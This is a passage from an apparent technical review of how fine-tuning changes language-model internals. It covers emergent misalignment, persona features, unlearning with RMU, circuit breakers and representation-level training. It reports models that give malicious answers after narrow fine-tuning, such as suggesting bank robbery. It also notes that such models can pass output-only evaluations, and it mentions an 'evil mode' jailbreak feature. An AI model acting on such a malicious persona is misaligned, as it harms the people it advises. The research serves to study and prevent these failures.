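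Consistent with this explanation, adding even one part web text for every ten parts of training data shrank the traces considerably, though in one model it also weakened the false beliefs that the training was supposed to instil. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Results from narrowly trained models may therefore exaggerate how easy it is to detect the effects of ordinary alignment training inside a model.

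### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this broad effect of narrow training emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced it by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly with suggestions including robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini.

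Wang and colleagues applied an SAE with 2.1 million features to GPT-4o's middle layer before and after fine-tuning. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and steered the original model with each of them. Ten had especially strong control over misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

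Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including villains and sarcastic advisers. When the training data consists of bad advice, making such a character more active raises the probability of every example at once, so it is an efficient way to lower the loss. It also brings out the character's opinions on other subjects.

The feature's activity had also risen substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misbehaviour appeared once the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Models trained with bad shares between 5% and those levels would have passed an evaluation of outputs alone.

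### Causes and by-products

A feature that becomes more active during training does not necessarily cause the new behaviour. It could be a side effect, or a response to another change that does cause it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this most clearly in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and matching models on good advice from the same fields. Comparing the two sets of models removes changes that come from the subject alone.

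Most of the 200 features that rose most had no apparent link to alignment, and many concerned the layout of a conversation or particular tokens. The researchers chose about 30 candidates per model whose descriptions sounded relevant, such as sarcasm or manipulation, and steered with each. Only 20% of the candidates caused misalignment, and the size of a feature's rise did not predict the strength of its effect. Features picked at random from the same 200 almost never had an effect. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a feature that normally responds to attempts to unlock an "evil" mode produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% for fine-tuning itself.

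Steering shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but researchers have to remove the direction to test whether a fine-tuned model relies on it. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tried both adding and removing directions in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They calculated a persona direction by subtracting the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. Removing it from a Qwen2.5 32B model trained on bad medical advice cut misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction made no difference. They also built a second persona direction without using any misaligned model. Adding it also caused misalignment, but removing it from the medical model did not help. Evidently, a direction can be sufficient to cause a behaviour even when a particular model that shows the behaviour doesn't depend on it.

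In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) intervened during training, starting from an unmodified Qwen2.5 14B model. The model was given identical responses twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the words are the same, the difference in activations reflects how the model represents the speaker. Four unrelated subjects gave largely overlapping sets of directions, so this structure existed before any harmful fine-tuning.

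Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while deleting those directions from the residual stream at every step. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but only to 27.5% when the deleted directions were random. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the deletion may have removed its ability to play a reckless adviser at all. Deleting the same directions from a model that was already misaligned reduced the misalignment by only about a third. Either the directions matter more while the behaviour is forming than afterwards, or other pathways in the model take over once it has formed.

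Even during training, suppressing a direction does not always reduce misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt steered the 32B model away from the persona direction while training it on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28%. In a 7B model they rose from about 24% to 50%. These results are compatible with Nadaf's, because steering subtracts a fixed amount and can push the model past neutral, while Nadaf's deletion sets the component to zero. But they show that developers cannot rely on suppressing a single direction to prevent misalignment whatever the training data.

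### Which layers, and how many weights?

In the four models Vetter and colleagues studied, the features that caused misalignment all came from middle layers. Features that changed in early layers mostly dealt with the structure of the prompt, and those that changed in later layers with the structure of the output. But the researchers examined only two or three layers per model, the ones for which suitable SAEs existed. Much of this literature focuses on middle layers because researchers expect the richest representations there, so it is hard to tell how much of the pattern comes from where they looked rather than from the models themselves.

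Training can also change the layer at which a property is easiest to read. In Llama 3.2 3B, Sinha and colleagues' preference probe worked best at layer 11 before training and after PPO or SimPO, but at layer 24 after KTO. A probe at layer 24 reads the accumulated effect of every layer before it, so this result doesn't mean that KTO changed the weights mainly at that layer.

Counting changed weights is more direct. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) counted them for seven reinforcement learning and preference algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DPO, across ten language models. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, they report that training changed only 5–30% of the weights and left the rest effectively unchanged, although nothing in the algorithms required this. When they trained only the weights that had changed and froze the others, they recovered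 the same accuracy and got a nearly identical model. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar figure for reinforcement learning, but reports that supervised fine-tuning left only about 5–15% of weights unchanged.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that training changed a small share of the entries in almost every weight matrix, rather than concentrating the changes in one small module. The changes were also nearly full-rank, which means they could affect almost every direction a matrix can represent. A change can be both sparse and full-rank. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with non-zero entries only on its diagonal has full rank while using 0.02% of its entries. LoRA does the reverse, because it can alter every entry of a matrix but only along a handful of directions. Changing few weights and changing few directions are therefore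 separate kinds of locality, and neither confines the change to a few layers.

A model can learn different things from the same output loss depending on which weight changes are allowed. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5 32B on insecure code, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. With LoRA, 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% with full fine-tuning. LoRA's weight changes were also more concentrated on the persona direction, at 3.7 times the level expected by chance, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. They suggest that a tightly limited update makes the model reuse a character it has already learned, while full fine-tuning lets it learn insecure coding as a separate skill.

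Within LoRA, the misalignment rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 (the narrowest setting) to 1.3% at rank 64, which fits that account. But the two methods did not show the same contrast when the training data was bad medical advice, and both gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time. In 7B and 14B versions of the model, training on insecure code caused little misalignment at any LoRA rank. The finding is best taken as proof that the allowed weight changes can matter a great deal, not as a general ranking of the two methods.

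Restricting weights also differs from restricting activations. Nadaf repeated the deletion experiment on the gradient, preventing the matrices that write to the residual stream from changing along the persona directions. Misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. This version trained fewer matrices than the activation experiment, so the two are not exactly comparable. The restriction plausibly failed because the original weights could already write along those directions, so training only had to change the inputs that triggered them.

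### Choosing where a model learns

In all these studies, researchers trained a model and then looked for where it had changed. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduces a way to choose the location in advance. The forward pass and the loss stay the same, but during backpropagation a data-dependent mask multiplies the gradient at chosen points in the network. The gradient passes where the mask is 1, and where it is 0 the example does not update the weights behind that point.

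A network with two parallel hidden values shows the effect:

h₁ = u₁ · x
h₂ = u₂ · x
y = h₁ + h₂

Let x, u₁ and u₂ all be 1, so that y = 2, and let the target be 3 with the loss ½(y − 3)². Both weights have a gradient of −1, and an ordinary step of size 0.1 raises each to 1.1. If the mask is 0 for h₁ and 1 for h₂, the same step leaves u₁ at 1 and raises u₂ to 1.1. The example has then changed only the second branch, so reversing that change would undo everything the network learned from it.

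One application is unlearning, the removal of an unwanted capability. During training, developers route the data that teaches the capability into one part of the network, then delete that part. In an experiment on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the mask took values from −1 to 1 depending on how typical each token was of the stories to be forgotten. A negative value reverses the gradient, so the weights behind it move away from predicting the token.

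A practical drawback of the method is that developers must know beforehand which capability they want to isolate. *Gradient Routing* compares choosing the routes to choosing a network's architecture, since both have to be worked out by trial for each problem. Developers must also train the model so that the rest of it still works once the chosen part is removed.

Training can confine learning to part of a model even when the loss is ordinary next-word prediction, which is computed only from the output. By contrast, Irpan and colleagues' loss is computed from the model's activations and trains nearly every layer.

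## If two models give the same outputs, do they have the same representations?

Two models can give the same output for every possible input and still have different activations. An output loss is the same for both. Some of these differences have no practical effect, but others change how a model responds to noise, unfamiliar inputs or further training.

### Rescaling the two-weight network

The two-weight network computes y = w₂ · w₁ · x, so its output depends only on the product of the weights. Multiplying w₁ by any nonzero number and dividing w₂ by the same number leaves every output unchanged. In the earlier example, one step of output training on w₂ alone gave w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2.1, while one step of training on the hidden value gave w₁ = 1.05 and w₂ = 2. Both products are 2.1, so the two networks compute the same function.

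Suppose both networks now take one more step on the output loss, with both weights trainable, a target of 3 and a step size of 0.1:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before | 1 and 2.1 | 1.05 and 2 |
| Output before | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Gradients for w₁ and w₂ | −1.89 and −0.9 | −1.8 and −0.945 |
| Weights after | 1.189 and 2.19 | 1.23 and 2.0945 |
| Output after | 2.604 | 2.576 |

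Networks that agreed on every input now disagree. At x = 1, and ignoring the product of the two weight changes, the step raises the output by

step size × (3 − y) × (w₁² + w₂²)

The sum of squares is 5.41 for the first network and 5.10 for the second. The gap is small because the weights are similar, but the symmetry also allows very different weights. For example, weights of 0.1 and 21 have the same product, but the same training step would move that network's output to about 41.8. Networks with the same outputs can therefore behave differently after more training, and larger models with matched outputs can also relearn at different speeds.

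### Rotating the residual stream

Transformers have a much larger symmetry, which Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, call computational invariance. Take an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Treating each residual stream vector as a row, change the weights as follows:

- embedding: W_embd becomes W_embd Q
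- weights that read from the stream: W_in becomes Qᵀ W_in
- weights that write to the stream: W_out becomes W_out Q
- unembedding: W_head becomes Qᵀ W_head

Any bias that a layer adds to the stream needs the same rotation. Because QQᵀ is the identity, each layer undoes the rotation as it reads the stream, computes what it computed before, and rotates its result before adding it back. The unembedding also undoes the rotation, so every output probability stays the same even though every vector in the residual stream has changed.

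Rotating the residual stream preserves the outputs only if the rotation doesn't interfere with the normalisation layers, which rescale the stream before it enters other layers. RMSNorm divides a vector by its length, which a rotation doesn't change. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the vector's entries, and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. For example, subtracting the average turns (1, 1) into zero, but if (1, 1) is first rotated to (1.41, 0), the result is (0.71, −0.71). Ashkboos and colleagues solve this by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights, which gives an equivalent network with RMSNorm. Normalisation layers often multiply each entry by a learned scale as well, and *QuaRot* (2024) notes that these scales must first be merged into the neighbouring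 weights.

Attention layers have additional symmetries. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) applies one rotation to the queries and keys, whose dot products determine which positions attend to which, and another to the values, which carry information between positions.

Ashkboos and colleagues used the invariance to compress models. They rotated the stream so that its main directions of variation lined up with individual entries, then deleted the entries that varied least. The rotation doesn't change the model's outputs, but the deletion makes the compressed model an approximation of the original. For Llama 2 70B, they removed up to 25% of the parameters and kept 99% of the original performance on standard tasks.

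A rotation is about as harmless as an internal difference can be. A probe or steering vector made for the original model will fail on the rotated one, but applying the same rotation to the probe or vector restores its effect exactly. The two models also remain rotated copies of each other through further training if the scales were absorbed beforehand and both models take the same plain gradient steps. Adam breaks the exact match because it adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

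### What equal probabilities do determine

Identifiability theory studies which properties of a model its output probabilities determine. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, build on a known result for models that end in a softmax, including GPT-style language models. Write f(x) for the final hidden vector on input x, and g(y) for the unembedding vector of token y. Then

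p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / (sum of the same expression over all tokens)

Comparing each token with a fixed reference token y₀ cancels the denominator:

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

If a second model with vectors f′ and g′ gives the same probabilities, the right-hand side must also be the same for every input and token. Let M be the number of entries in f(x). If M of the differences g(y) − g(y₀) point in independent directions, they give M equations, which is enough to solve for f(x):

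f(x) = A f′(x)

The matrix A is the same for all inputs. The two models' final representations are therefore equal up to an invertible linear transformation.

The proof assumes a diversity condition, meaning that the unembedding vectors and the final hidden vectors each spread across all M dimensions. Suppose M is 2 and all the unembedding vectors lie on one line. Moving f(x) at right angles to that line would then change no probability, so the probabilities would not determine f(x). Language models probably meet the condition, since they have far more tokens than dimensions. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and on the order of a thousand dimensions. An image classifier with ten classes and hundreds of dimensions can't meet it.

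Unlike a rotation, a general linear transformation can stretch some directions and shrink others. A linear probe still works after conversion by A, but the transformation does not preserve distances and angles. Stretching can also affect later training, as rescaling did in the two-weight network. Nielsen and colleagues note that, partly for this kind of reason, Simon Kornblith and others want similarity measures to ignore rotations but not stretching.

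The theorem covers only the representation that feeds the output layer. Differences in log-probability are linear in that representation, which makes the equations easy to solve. Many nonlinear layers follow a middle layer, and they could compensate for much more complicated rearrangements of its representation. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending the theorem to earlier layers as an open problem.

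### When outputs are nearly equal

Separately trained models rarely assign exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence between two models does not guarantee similar final representations. They start with a model in which each input's hidden vector is closest in direction to the unembedding vector of its correct label. To make the second model, they shuffle the positions of the labels and move each group of hidden vectors along with its label. Each input still gets the correct answer, but the wrong labels nearest to it change. Lengthening the unembedding vectors in both models pushes the probability of the correct answer towards 1, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero without any change to the hidden vectors.

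In a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the length increased from 3 to 18. The correlation between the two sets of hidden vectors, after the best linear matching, never exceeded 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The KL divergence between two models can be small even when they assign very different relative probabilities to unlikely answers, because it gives those answers little weight. Suppose one model gives a photo probabilities of 0.999 for "truck", 0.0009 for "automobile" and 0.0001 for "horse", and another swaps the last two. The KL divergence is only about 0.002, although "automobile" is nine times as likely as "horse" under the first model and one-ninth as likely under the second.

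In RLHF, developers often penalise KL divergence from the starting model, but the theorem implies that this penalty can't guarantee an unchanged final representation. The theorem doesn't imply that large changes are likely, because a fine-tuned model starts with the original's representations, unlike the shuffled model in the theorem. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, a stronger KL penalty was associated with smaller internal changes.

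Nielsen and colleagues propose a distance that takes unlikely answers seriously, the log-likelihood variance (LLV) distance. For each label y, its main part measures how much the following difference varies across inputs:

log p(y | x) / s(y) − log p′(y | x) / s′(y)

Here s(y) is the standard deviation, across inputs, of log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x), and s′(y) is the same quantity for the second model. A matching calculation fixes the input and varies the label. The distance is the largest standard deviation found in either calculation, apart from two terms with a very small weight that compare the scales themselves.

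If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the models' representations is at most 2Mε, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is about 0.00012 for vectors with 4,096 entries. The result is also somewhat circular. To make the dissimilarity measure ignore the matrix A, Nielsen and colleagues multiply the hidden vectors by differences between unembedding vectors. By the equation above, that product is a difference in log-probabilities, so both sides of the bound compare the models' outputs.

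They trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of photos in ten classes, with a final representation of only two numbers so that they could plot it. In one network the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another they lay between the automobiles and the horses. This resembles the shuffling in the proof. The two networks had similar test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but different representations, with an LLV distance of about 1.55. However, their outputs were not nearly identical, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1.

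On an artificial task with two-dimensional inputs, the researchers trained networks with layers of 16 to 256 units, using 20 random starting points for each width. Wider networks had closer outputs and more similar representations, and varied less from run to run. Large models might therefore have similar representations more often than the theorem requires, though the networks tested were much smaller.

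### Equal on the training data, or on every input

Training also compares outputs only on the training inputs. If a network has two inputs and the second is zero in every training example, the weight on the second input can take any value without affecting the loss. Two such networks could give identical outputs in training but different outputs when the second input is not zero.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived every set of weights with which a linear network with one hidden layer fits a dataset as well as possible. The hidden activations can be almost arbitrary, as long as they keep the information needed to produce the output. In one example, they arranged the hidden representations of a set of items into the shape of an elephant without affecting the network's answers. They also trained a nonlinear network on handwritten digits, then adjusted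 it until its hidden activations on 1,024 training images resembled a picture of two elephants. Its predicted labels on the whole training set stayed the same.

Braun and colleagues also asked what would force the hidden representations to reflect the structure of the task, so that related items have similar activations. In their linear networks, robustness to noise in the weights does this, but low error on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. In the two-weight network, for example, an error in w₁ reaches the output multiplied by w₂, and an error in w₂ reaches it multiplied by w₁. At x = 1, the expected increase in loss therefore grows with w₁² + w₂², the same sum that set the size of the training step. Minimising this increase while keeping the same output requires the two weights to have equal magnitude. In the larger networks, it fixes the hidden representations except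 for rotation or reflection.

Starting from digit classifiers trained in the normal way, they made four changes that preserve the outputs on the training data and then added noise:

| Change to the network | Outputs preserved on | Noise that became more harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Scale a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down | Every input | Noise in the weights |
| Add units whose outgoing weights are zero | Every input | Noise in the weights |
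| Duplicate units and halve their outgoing weights | Every input | Noise in the weights, but less so |
| Alter input weights along directions absent from the training data | Training inputs | Noise in the inputs |

With almost no noise, none of the four changes raised the error on test images, so an ordinary test would have missed them. These networks show what is possible, but Braun and colleagues do not study which solutions training reaches. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that the starting point can affect this for networks learning a simple linear function by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard form of training on small samples of data.

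### Fractured entangled representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that ordinary training tends to produce badly organised representations even when the outputs are perfect. Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people "bred" pictures by repeatedly selecting the ones they liked. A small network generates each picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every pixel, and researchers can draw each hidden unit's activations as a picture too.

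Kumar and colleagues compared a network that had evolved on Picbreeder to draw a skull with a second network that they trained with SGD to reproduce the picture. The second network had the same layers but started from random weights. The two skulls look the same, but the networks' hidden units differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show irregular patterns, and symmetry appears only in the final output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can widen the mouth or close one eye, while changing one in the trained network distorts the whole picture.

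The trained network's organisation is called a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms handle what should be one concept, such as the symmetry of a face, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the problem as two representations that match on observed outputs but differ when someone intervenes on them.

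The disorder in the trained network is unlikely to be a harmless change of basis that a suitable rotation would undo. Kumar and colleagues still found it when they used the principal components of the activations as directions, and when they changed all the weights together along random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how one describes the hidden layer. It is less certain whether the disorder causes practical problems. The trained network already gives the right colour at every pixel, so any problems would have to appear when someone modified it or trained it further. Distortion after arbitrary weight changes is only indirect evidence that they would.

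The evidence from language models is harder to interpret, because researchers have no well-organised network with the same outputs to compare them with. Kumar and colleagues cite studies of the models' internals, which found that they often do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, such as one that applies only to a certain range of numbers, rather than one general method. Claude, for example, added 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates. GPT-3's behaviour also suggests that it used separate mechanisms for the same sum, because it could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 handles both, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it may have learned a single general method or may just have seen enough examples to cover the gaps. They also accept that more data, different architectures or changes to training could reduce the problem.

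In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues call the Picbreeder evidence limited because the pictures are synthetic products of human selection. They found that gradient descent can produce partly organised networks if the wiring and depth are right. When they kept the evolved network's sparse connections and retrained the other weights, many hidden units became symmetric. They also started from a dense network, repeatedly removed units that duplicated others, and retrained the rest. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made it more orderly.

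To score the results, Do and colleagues changed each weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. Three standard pruning methods scored zero on all three test pictures, while their method always scored above zero. This suggests that the architecture, and not only gradient descent, is partly responsible for disorganised representations, but it also supports Kumar and colleagues' observation that dense networks trained in the usual way end up disorganised. Do and colleagues tested only small networks that draw pictures.

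Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept the architecture and changed the loss. Two of the researchers had also worked on the original paper. They trained a second network to reconstruct the first network's hidden activations after squeezing them through a layer of only two or four units, and added the reconstruction error to the first network's loss:

total loss = error on the task + λ × reconstruction error

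The extra loss rewards regularity because regular patterns are easier to compress. On a Picbreeder butterfly, it produced more symmetric hidden units and a nearly identical picture, though the butterfly's body was slightly worse. The results varied with the random starting weights.

The second experiment tested whether such a loss affects anything besides appearance. A small transformer was trained on half of all the division problems modulo 97. Such a network quickly gets all its training problems right but learns to solve the other half only much later, a delay known as grokking. With weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights during training, the median run needed 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the held-out problems. Adding the compression loss to the MLP activations reduced this to 48,000 or 31,000 steps, depending on the version, and adding it to the attention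 weights reduced it to as few as 8,000.

For most of the training, networks that gave the same near-perfect answers to the training problems differed completely on new ones. A loss on internal quantities greatly shortened that period, but weight decay has a similar effect without using activations. With neither technique, the median run needed 1,255,000 steps, about 13 times as many as with weight decay alone.

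## How do representation-level methods use losses and outputs?

Sheppard and colleagues trained one network with two losses at once, one on its answers and one on its hidden activations. Most methods that go by the name "representation-level" are also mixtures. The name covers four choices, and developers can make each one separately:

- what the loss or reward measures: the model's activations, its output probabilities or the text it writes
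- what training changes: the model's own weights, LoRA additions, or a small added module that edits activations
- where the target comes from: human preferences, reference answers, another model's activations or even a random vector
- what stays attached when people use the model: nothing, or an edit that runs with every prompt

A method can work on activations in one of these respects and resemble ordinary training in the other three.

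### Unlearning with a random target

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer systems. They contrast their method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), with the usual practice of training on "a loss on their outputs". RMU uses two copies of a model, one frozen and one that training updates. For each token of a hazardous text, the updated copy has the loss

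forget loss = ‖h − c·u‖²

Here h is the activation vector at a chosen layer. The vector u has length 1 and random positive entries, which stay the same throughout training, and c sets the length of the target. For each token of a harmless text, the loss is

retain loss = ‖h − h_frozen‖²

Li and colleagues average each loss over the tokens and minimise

forget loss + α × retain loss

where α sets the balance between the two. Suppose that activations have only two entries, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10. The target is then (6, 8), and a token with activations (1, 0) has a forget loss of 25 + 64 = 89. Every hazardous token has the same target, so training pushes the model to stop distinguishing one hazardous passage from another. The activations also become much larger, which in the researchers' experiments made them hard for later layers to process.

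Li and colleagues compute the loss at a single layer and update only that layer and the two before it. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) separately tunes the layer where RMU's loss is computed, the layers to update, and the parameters to update within those layers.

Text and answers guide the method even though the loss contains no answers. Li and colleagues sorted the data by what the text says, taking hazardous texts from biology papers and GitHub documents on cyberattacks, and harmless ones from Wikipedia. They judged success by the model's answers. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, the accuracy of Zephyr 7B, an open model, fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

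*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) changes only RMU's target. It replaces the random direction with a vector of +1s and −1s, weighted by how much each dimension of the activations matters for the hazardous text. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes retain losses that compare the output log-probabilities of the updated and original models. A developer who combined one of these retain losses with RMU's forget loss would be training on activations for the forget data and on outputs for the retain data.

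*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) introduces a method called ELM. The researchers run the model on hazardous documents with the prefix "As an expert in bioweapons:", with the same prefix but "novice" in place of "expert", and with no prefix. They then train the model to shift its next-token probabilities towards those produced with the "novice" prefix and away from those produced with the "expert" prefix. The loss depends only on outputs, but training changes only LoRA additions to the early layers. RMU also confines its weight changes to part of the network, but it uses a loss on internal activations.

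### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, extended RMU from hazardous knowledge to harmful responses in general. They found that a random target needed a lot of tuning and wasn't necessary. Their rerouting loss, which they apply to harmful text, instead pushes the activations away from their original direction:

rerouting loss = ReLU(cos(h, h_frozen))

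The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Because of the ReLU, training gains nothing by turning the vectors further once they are at right angles. On harmless text, the retain loss is the distance ‖h − h_frozen‖. At step t of a run with T steps, the total is

α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with equal weight on both losses. It updates LoRA adapters, and nothing extra runs when people use the model.

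Zou and colleagues describe the method as operating directly on representations rather than on input or output text, but they chose the examples by their text. The harmful set consists of harmful responses, and the harmless set includes ordinary conversations and, for Llama 3, extra examples of refusals. Llama 3 usually refuses harmful requests, so its activations on a request followed by a harmful answer might reflect refusal more than harm. To avoid this, they deleted the requests and kept the answers. They also chose the training settings by testing attacks on the resulting models, which measures outputs.

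Zou and colleagues also rely on outputs to explain why circuit breakers should generalise. They argue that if the training data covers the harmful outputs, developers don't need to anticipate the endless ways an attacker can disguise a request. How well circuit breakers and RMU withstand attacks and further training is a separate question from how they work.

### Distillation through hidden states

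In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher. In the on-policy version, the student writes a response, both models process it, and training reduces the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities at each position. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRD*, train on the same responses but compare hidden states at selected layers:

‖student's activations − teacher's activations‖²

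after normalisation. Irpan and colleagues' activation loss has the same form, except that the model's own activations on a clean prompt play the part of the teacher.

Yang and colleagues give two reasons for the change, one of which is noise. The most common output version estimates the divergence from a single sampled token, and as the student approaches the teacher, the useful part of the gradient shrinks faster than its variance. Their hidden-state loss avoids this sampling. Comparing all the token probabilities also avoids it, though this takes much more memory, so the advantage does not come from using activations.

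The other reason comes from Yang and colleagues, who argue that the output layer discards most of what the teacher has computed, and that models with nearly equal outputs can have very different hidden states. This argument holds only partly for the last layer, because Nielsen and colleagues' equations imply that models with the same unembedding matrix and exactly equal probabilities normally have the same final hidden vectors. It is much stronger for the middle layers, and for probabilities that are close but not equal.

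In tests on competition mathematics with 1.5-billion-parameter models, hidden-state matching brought the student up to the teacher's performance, while the output methods did not. On one set of problems, it scored 2.7 points higher than the best output method. It also trained 1.44 times as fast.

The basic method requires a student and teacher with the same architecture and compatible starting weights. Yang and colleagues found that corresponding hidden states in different architectures had a cosine similarity of zero, even when the vectors had the same length. They solved this by fitting a linear map from each model into a small shared space, freezing both maps, and matching the models there. Output distillation needs no such maps if the two models share a vocabulary, because each probability refers to the same token in both. Yang and colleagues also note that developers can train on the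 sum of the hidden-state loss and the output loss.

### Editing activations to improve outputs

*ReFT* (2024), short for representation finetuning, reverses two of RMU's choices. The original weights stay frozen, and training learns an edit to the residual stream at chosen layers and positions in the prompt. The main version replaces h with

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R has a few rows, each a direction in the residual stream at right angles to the others. Rh is the current value of h along those directions, and Wh + b is a learned replacement. Rᵀ maps the difference between the two back to the residual stream, where it is added to h. Suppose h is (2, 5, 1), R has the single row (1, 0, 0), W is (0, 1, 0) and b is −1. The replacement value is then 5 − 1 = 4, and the edited vector is (4, 5, 1), which differs from h only along R's row.

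R, W and b all come from lowering the usual cross-entropy on the tokens of a reference answer:

loss = −Σ log p(correct token, with the edit in place)

ReFT trains an edit to the hidden states of a frozen model. The gradient starts at the output and travels back through the frozen layers to the edit. Hidden states that make the right words equally likely have the same loss. The edit must stay in place when people use the model, because the original weights don't change. The ReFT paper reports that the method trains 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA.

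Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, use the same arrangement to teach preferences. They begin by switching off one attention head at a time, and measure how this changes the model's lead for the preferred response over the rejected one. Then they freeze the model and learn small edits to the outputs of a few influential heads. In the simplest version, each edit is a constant vector, like a steering vector. Training lowers a loss of the same form as DPO's:

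loss = −log σ(βA)

A = (lead for the preferred response with the edits) − (lead without them)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, β sets the scale, and a small penalty discourages large edits. The lead is the difference between the two responses' scores. Zhang and colleagues calculate each score from the model's output scores for that response's tokens. The model's outputs therefore determine both where the edits go and what they are.

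The edits have between 256 and 16,384 trainable numbers, and developers can remove them at any time. On a summarisation task, judges preferred summaries by GPT-J, an older open model, to human ones 44.4% of the time before training, 61.7% with the edits and 62.1% after DPO. This comparison is only approximate because the two methods were not matched for data or computing power.

The results also depended on when the edits were applied. In a task where the supplied text contradicts what the model remembers, Zhang and colleagues trained one set of edits to Llama 3 8B's representations for the prompt alone and another for the prompt and the response. About 82% of responses contained the correct answer in both cases. But 64.7% of responses consisted of exactly that answer with edits to the prompt alone, and none did with edits to both. Methods with the same kind of loss and the same frozen weights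 can therefore produce quite different behaviour.

*The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) edits SAE features, which people can label. It trains a small module to adjust the features to satisfy a preference objective, then examines which ones the module uses. The module relied disproportionately on features for style and formatting and less on those for concepts such as honesty. The result reflects the preference data as well as the model, since the module learned whatever raised the preference score.

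### Features as rewards

Internal information can also enter training through the reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used this approach at Goodfire, an interpretability company, to reduce false statements by Google's Gemma 3 12B. Checking facts with a large model and web search is too expensive to repeat throughout reinforcement learning, so they paid for the checks once and trained probes to predict the results:

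1. Gemma wrote long factual answers. Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims and used web search to label each as supported or false.
2. The researchers trained probes on the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma to find claims and predict these labels.
3. When the probes flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it. Gemini graded a sample of these responses, and two more probes learned to predict the grades, one for retractions and one for corrections.
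4. During reinforcement learning, the reward was the relevant probe's score multiplied by a language model's scores for legibility and for staying on topic.

The update to the trained copy was ordinary reinforcement learning. According to Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's shorter account of the work, about 360 training steps cost roughly $2,500. With Gemini as the grader, the same money would have paid for three to five steps.

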